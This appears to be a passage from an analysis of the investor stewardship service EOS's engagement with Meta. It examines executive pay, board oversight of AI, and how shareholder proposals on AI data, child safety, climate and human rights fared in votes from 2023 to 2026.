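A board's formal powers don't show whether directors use them. Glassman and Gornsztejn describe asking boards for examples of when they challenged the chief executive and how he responded, especially where he is also a founder with extra votes. EOS made a similar request to Facebook in 2020. Kimmitt's 2026 letter to shareholders describes the board's oversight of AI strategy, infrastructure and youth safety, but gives no example of directors changing Zuckerberg's mind.

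### Pay and clawbacks

In 2023, EOS called pay at Meta excessive and said the company disclosed no clawback policy (a means of recovering pay), no stock ownership guidelines and no holding periods for executives.

EOS appears to have been wrong about the ownership guidelines. Meta says it adopted them in September 2018 and last amended them in June 2023, four months before EOS published its assessment. They require executives to own 24,400 shares or $4 million of stock, whichever is less, within five years. The $4 million is about four times the salary of most of Meta's top executives. EOS looks for at least six times salary, but it applies that test to chief executives, and Zuckerberg easily passes because he has a $1 salary and a vast shareholding. The guidelines restrict share sales only for people who fall below the target because of something such as a drop in the share price, so they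 do little to address EOS's complaint about holding periods.

Meta now has a clawback policy that lets it recover certain incentive pay after an accounting restatement caused by material noncompliance with reporting rules. EOS wants clawbacks to cover misconduct and reputational damage as well. Under Meta's policy, an executive responsible for a serious privacy failure could keep their incentive pay if the accounts did not need restating.

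Pay for the four top executives below Zuckerberg has not changed much. Each received $20 million to $25 million in 2025, compared with $23 million to $26 million in 2023. By Meta's own comparison, their target pay was at or above roughly the 85th percentile of its peers. Zuckerberg's total was $25.1 million, nearly all of it for security and private aircraft.

EOS might like the simplicity of Meta's executive pay, because the share awards depend on continued service rather than complicated targets. But EOS also wants executives to hold shares for the long term, and the 2025 awards began to vest less than two months after Meta granted them. The committee uses its judgment to decide bonuses. In 2025 it raised the target bonus from 75% to 200% of salary, then set the payout at 115% of target without having given any company priority a specific target or weight.

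Shareholders have an advisory vote on executive pay only every three years. In the last one, in 2025, 89% of votes were in favour. Zuckerberg's shares made up about 69% of the votes cast on most items in 2026. If turnout was similar in 2025 and he supported the pay plan, about a third of the outside vote went against it. A proposal to hold the vote annually failed in 2026, despite winning 87.3% of the outside vote.

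### Who oversees AI?

EOS expects a board to have AI expertise and to make clear who is accountable for AI, and suggests an ethics committee as one option. Barnes and El Moufti say EOS checks this by reading committee charters and reviewing directors' expertise.

In June 2025, Meta replaced two board committees, one for audit and risk oversight and the other for privacy and product compliance. The new audit and privacy committee oversees generative AI, cybersecurity, youth well-being and content, and the new risk and strategy committee looks at technology and product strategy. Meta has no separate ethics committee.

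The new arrangement makes accountability fairly clear, because Killefer chairs the committee in charge of AI compliance. But it also adds to the workload of the directors who check the accounts. Killefer, Alford and Arnold must oversee the safety of Meta's AI products as well as its financial reporting, tax, legal compliance and privacy programme. Alford is also eBay's chief financial officer and chairs Meta's committee on pay and governance.

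EOS at Federated Hermes says in its guidelines that it does not expect audit committees to oversee risks beyond financial reporting, because US law already gives them so many duties in that area. If they also oversee matters such as data privacy or cybersecurity, EOS may challenge the arrangement and reflect its concern in votes on their members. It has not applied this view consistently, since it welcomed a similar widening of the audit committee's role at Alphabet. EOS has published no opinion on Meta's new committees.

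AI expertise is the weaker point. Meta's profiles of the three audit and privacy members list finance, compliance, product development and entrepreneurship, but not AI. Songhurst, a technology investor, is the only independent director whose profile mentions AI experience. He chairs the risk and strategy committee, which met twice in 2025.

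## Votes on shareholder proposals about AI, child safety and human rights

Every year since at least 2023, shareholders have asked Meta for reports on subjects that EOS also raises with the company, such as child safety and AI. None of these proposals has passed. EOS has clearly stated its support for three of them: one in 2025 on child safety, one in 2026 on AI training data, and another in 2026 on data centres' effect on Meta's climate goals. Its position on most of the others is unknown.

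### How EOS judges a proposal

EOS decides case by case. In its 2025 guidelines for North America, EOS at Federated Hermes lists the factors it considers:

- whether the proposal's aims match EOS's own engagement plan
- what it would add to what the company already does or has promised
- how much the issue matters to the company's long-term value
- what the board has done to engage with the proponents
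- what good or harm the proposal could do to the company

The guidelines don't rank these factors or list prescriptiveness among them, although EOS often gives it as a reason for opposing a proposal. In 2025 many Canadian companies received proposals to commit to a government code of conduct on generative AI. Adeniyi-Jones and Barnes (2025), in *Proposals fall as shareholders adjust to market sea-change*, explain that EOS generally supports the code but thought the proposals too prescriptive, because they asked companies to sign up instead of asking their boards to study whether they should.

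EOS can be more relaxed about this in North America, where proposals usually aren't binding. *Social issues rise up voting season agenda* (Wilson and Jernegan, 2022) describes proposals asking banks to stop financing new fossil fuel projects. EOS recommended supporting them at five American and Canadian banks, but opposed a similar proposal at Standard Chartered in Britain, where the result could have been binding.

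EOS may also recommend voting against a shareholder proposal if the company has responded well to private engagement. In 2024 shareholders asked Nestlé to set a target for increasing the share of its sales from healthier products. EOS supported the aim but recommended voting against the proposal, partly because Nestlé had responded well to engagement since 2022 (*Disputes proliferate in fractious vote season*, 2024).

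EOS sometimes considers the proponent's motives too. In 2023 it opposed a proposal for a civil rights audit at Apple because the proponent seemed to want the opposite of the audit that EOS had supported there a year earlier.

EOS opposed management on 70% of US shareholder proposals in the first half of 2022 and 52% in the first half of 2025. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that EOS became stricter in judging proposals, since Adeniyi-Jones and Barnes also report that the proposals' quality declined.

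### Advertising, child safety and misinformation in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 a shareholder proposal for Meta to report on targeted advertising won 17% of the vote, and one for a report on child safety won 16%. Adeniyi-Jones and Beatty (2023), in *Investor dissension mounts as temperatures rise*, write that EOS's digital rights principles "informed" its recommendations on both, but do not say what it recommended. EOS asks for much the same things in its principles, so it probably supported both proposals, but it has not confirmed this.

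Both subjects returned in 2024, when Open MIC, a non-profit that campaigns on technology companies, and two co-filers also submitted a proposal on AI and misinformation. They asked Meta for an annual report covering the risks from its role in spreading or generating false information through generative AI, what it would do about the harm, and how it would measure success. Fortune (2024) reported that Meta's board called the report unnecessary, pointing to the company's "five pillars of Responsible AI" and its spending on safety.

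Most outside shareholders disagreed with the board on this proposal. Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) puts support at 56.3% of the outside vote, while Proxy Preview's *2024 ESG Proxy Vote Alerts* (2024) puts it at 53.6%. One source may have swapped two digits, though Open MIC also excluded a few other insiders, which may account for the difference. Proxy Preview estimated outside support for the other two proposals at 59.1% for child safety and 46.3% for targeted advertising. EOS's recommendations on all three are unknown.

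### Child safety in 2025

The child safety proposal that EOS supported in 2025 came from Proxy Impact, a firm that organises shareholder campaigns. According to its *Shareholders to Demand Action from Mark Zuckerberg and Meta on Child Safety*, the firm sought targets and quantitative metrics showing whether Meta had reduced harm to children. It argued that Meta had been under pressure for years over the dangers children face on its platforms.

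EOS agreed that Meta needed better metrics, and suggested the number of underage users it detects over a given period. It also suggested performance targets to focus management's attention, and wanted Meta to address mental health and device addiction as well as sexual exploitation. Adeniyi-Jones and Barnes acknowledge that Meta had taken "steps in the right direction", but investors couldn't tell how well they were working. EOS's request was not very prescriptive, because Meta could still choose its own safety measures and targets.

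Another proposal that year asked Meta for a transparency report on its decisions about child sexual abuse material. Adeniyi-Jones and Barnes write that such information could help shareholders judge the financial risks, and that Meta and Apple seem to put adults' privacy ahead of children's safety without doing enough about the resulting harm. They seem to be arguing for a vote in favour, but they state a recommendation only on the other child safety proposal, so EOS's position on this one is unknown. They also don't explain how Meta should balance children's safety against privacy, which EOS also wants it to protect.

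Client records don't always show votes at individual companies. EOS at Federated Hermes' *Voting Report* (2025) for the Mineworkers' Pension Scheme, a British fund, covers the quarter of Meta's shareholder meeting but gives only combined totals for 1,081 meetings.

EOS's position is also unknown on two other 2025 proposals, which returned in 2026. One asked Meta to report on antisemitism and other hate on its platforms, and won 14.6% of the vote (Business Wire, 2025). JLens (2026), the Jewish investor network that filed it, puts the proposal's share of the outside vote at nearly 47% and notes that ISS backed it. ISS's support is weak evidence of EOS's position, because EOS has its own guidelines. The other proposal was about AI training data and won 9.9%.

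### The 2026 ballot

Meta didn't try to exclude any shareholder proposals from its 2026 ballot, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by the proxy adviser Glass Lewis. Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none of them reached a vote.

Six of the proposals at Meta concerned AI, content, child safety, human rights or data centres. The percentages for all votes below are based on the counts in Meta's official filing and exclude abstentions. The outside-vote estimates come from *Meta AGM Results*.

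| Report requested | All votes | Outside vote | EOS clients' policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of external data in AI | 10.2% | 32.9% | In favour |
| Climate commitments and data centres | 6.9% | 22.3% | In favour |
| Use of AI chatbot conversations | 6.6% | 21.3% | Unknown |
| Antisemitism and other hate | 6.6% | 21.3% | Unknown |
| Human rights due diligence | 4.2% | 13.6% | Unknown |
| Child safety and executive pay | 3.4% | 11.1% | Unknown |

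The filing confirms the 10.2% that Glass Lewis reports for AI data, with 503.7 million votes in favour and 4.45 billion against.

**AI training data.** The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative watchdog group, asked Meta to report annually on the risks of using external data unethically or improperly in its AI, how it reduces those risks, and how it measures whether those efforts work. The group argued that AI developers are running short of good data and may turn to personal information, copyrighted works or business secrets. It also cited Meta's privacy record, including a €1.2 billion fine in the EU.

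In Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the board replied that the company already reviews these risks and explains its use of data. Meta trains its AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's chats with its AI, but not on private messages unless someone in the conversation shares them with the AI. In Europe and the UK, Meta relies on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require consent, to use personal information from public and licensed sources.

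The policies of EOS's clients supported the proposal because it would give shareholders a better basis for assessing the risks. The decision seems fairly easy under EOS's tests. The board described Meta's review process but not what the reviews had found or how well the safeguards worked, so a report could have added information. Meta's legal basis also falls short of the consent EOS wants. EOS evidently doesn't reject a proposal just because a conservative group filed it.

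**Data centres and climate.** A group led by the shareholder advocacy organisation As You Sow and the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) asked how Meta would meet its climate commitments as AI increases its demand for energy. They said Meta's direct emissions from data centre energy use had risen 223% since 2019. They also pointed to Louisiana, where the local utility plans three gas turbines as Meta builds a $27 billion data centre, and to Nebraska, where Meta's demand for power had helped delay the closure of a coal plant.

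Meta's board replied that the company has had net zero emissions from its operations and purchased energy since 2020, and matches all its annual electricity use with clean and renewable energy. Meta had contracts for more than 30 gigawatts of these energy projects, and nearly 12 gigawatts were operating. Both sides could be right, because Meta can buy enough clean power to match its annual use while a particular data centre runs on electricity from gas. But the proponents were worried about Meta's commitment to reach net zero by 2030, and the board didn't mention that date in its reply.

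The policies of EOS's clients supported this proposal and similar ones at Alphabet and Amazon. Barnes and El Moufti give the same reason in all three cases, which is that the company could improve its disclosures. The Amazon proposal received 18.4% of the vote, much closer to Meta's outside vote than to Meta's official result.

**Chatbot conversations.** Since December 2025 Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertising and content. Mercy Investment Services, a Catholic investor, and two co-filers asked for a data protection impact assessment, arguing that these conversations can reveal intimate details and that users cannot fully opt out. Meta's board replied that users can adjust the ads they see, and that Meta doesn't use conversations about topics such as health, religion or politics to show them ads. That exclusion protects users, but the board did not identify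 a way to opt out of the collection altogether. The request closely matches what EOS says about consent, so a vote against it would be surprising.

JLens again asked how well Meta deals with antisemitism and other hate. It cited an Anti-Defamation League finding that antisemitic comments on the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress increased fivefold after Meta loosened its rules in January 2025. JLens also warned that poor moderation could drive away advertisers. The board pointed to Meta's ban on hateful conduct and its regular enforcement reports. EOS could reasonably have supported or opposed the proposal, because it wants effective moderation but had praised those enforcement reports in 2022.

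Azzad Asset Management's proposal on human rights due diligence asked for a report on how well Meta prevents its content moderation from contributing to mass human rights violations in conflict zones, particularly Gaza. It cited a 2022 review by the consultancy BSR, which found that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression. Meta's board replied that Meta had commissioned the review, published the recommendations and issued a final progress update in December 2025.

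Barnes and El Moufti list Meta among the technology companies that received proposals about high-risk regions. They say some of these proposals were too prescriptive or lacked clear financial relevance, but they don't say whether Meta's was one of them. EOS did support a proposal at the shipping company Maersk because Maersk disclosed too little about how it carries out due diligence or checks that it works, and Azzad made a similar complaint about Meta.

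Proxy Impact asked the board's compensation committee to study whether executives' pay could depend partly on improving child safety. It argued in *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026) that lawsuits and new laws could force Meta to redesign its platforms, which could reduce engagement and weaken its advertising. Meta's board replied that the committee is best placed to design pay and already considers progress on "societal issues" when setting bonuses.

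EOS may have found this proposal harder to decide on. It has criticised pay at Meta and in 2023 recommended voting against the compensation committee's chair, but it prefers simple pay plans and tries not to prescribe particular metrics.

### Where EOS drew the line

EOS's clients' policies opposed a 2026 proposal asking IBM to report on how it eliminates bias from its AI models. Barnes and El Moufti attribute the decision to a review of IBM's practices and to what EOS had learned in past conversations with the company. EOS presumably concluded that IBM was already doing enough for a report to add little. EOS clearly did not object to the subject, since bias was a major theme of its first AI paper, in 2019.

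Barnes and El Moufti don't describe those practices, so other shareholders can't check the judgment. EOS may have learned enough in private not to need a report, but most of IBM's shareholders weren't in those meetings. EOS works for its clients and has no duty to inform everyone else, but its approach lets a company keep EOS from supporting public disclosure by being open with it in private.

EOS can treat a company's good practice as a reason to oppose a proposal or to support one, which makes its votes hard to predict. In 2026 its clients' policies supported proposals for reports on "human first" AI at the largest Canadian banks, and Barnes and El Moufti cite the banks' progress on disclosure as one reason. EOS encourages companies to accept proposals that fit the direction they are already taking, which may explain why progress counted in favour of these proposals.

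### Do these reports help investors?

Meta's board says the reports would duplicate its existing work. It ended its replies to five of the six 2026 proposals with the same sentence, calling the requested report unnecessary and of no additional benefit to shareholders. It said almost exactly the same about AI misinformation in 2024.

The strongest evidence on Meta's side is that all six proposals would have failed in 2026 even without Zuckerberg's votes, whereas outside shareholders overwhelmingly supported ending the dual-class structure. Glass Lewis concludes that investors give boards considerable freedom in overseeing AI and are reluctant to overrule them unless a proponent has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. At Alphabet, a proposal to make the audit committee formally responsible for AI won only 3.7% of the vote.

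But investors have also become less willing to support such proposals in general. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026. The vote for JLens's proposal on hate fell by more than half in a year, although the request was similar and Meta still waited for user reports before acting on less severe violations. So these results are weak evidence that Meta's disclosures had improved.

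The case for the reports is that Meta's replies mostly describe its policies and processes, while the proponents asked whether these work. For example, the number of underage users Meta detects would help an investor estimate its exposure to Australia's ban on social media for under-16s. The reports would cost a company of Meta's size little, and most of the proposals let it leave out confidential information. A frank account of its failures could still help people who are suing Meta. The board didn't raise this objection, but it may be a better one than duplication.

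Meta would also write most of these reports itself, and it could disclose as little in them as it did about its assessment of the January 2025 moderation changes. EOS's request for specific metrics is sensible because a company can't easily replace a number with a description of its policies.

A defeated proposal can lead to change. In 2021, EOS co-filed a proposal on climate reporting at Berkshire Hathaway, where insiders held about 35% of the votes through a dual-class structure. The proposal failed, but Wilson and Jernegan report that Berkshire's audit committee then added climate risk to its charter and the company became open to talks with EOS. EOS believes most outside shareholders had supported that proposal, which put more pressure on Berkshire's board than any of these six put on Meta's in 2026.
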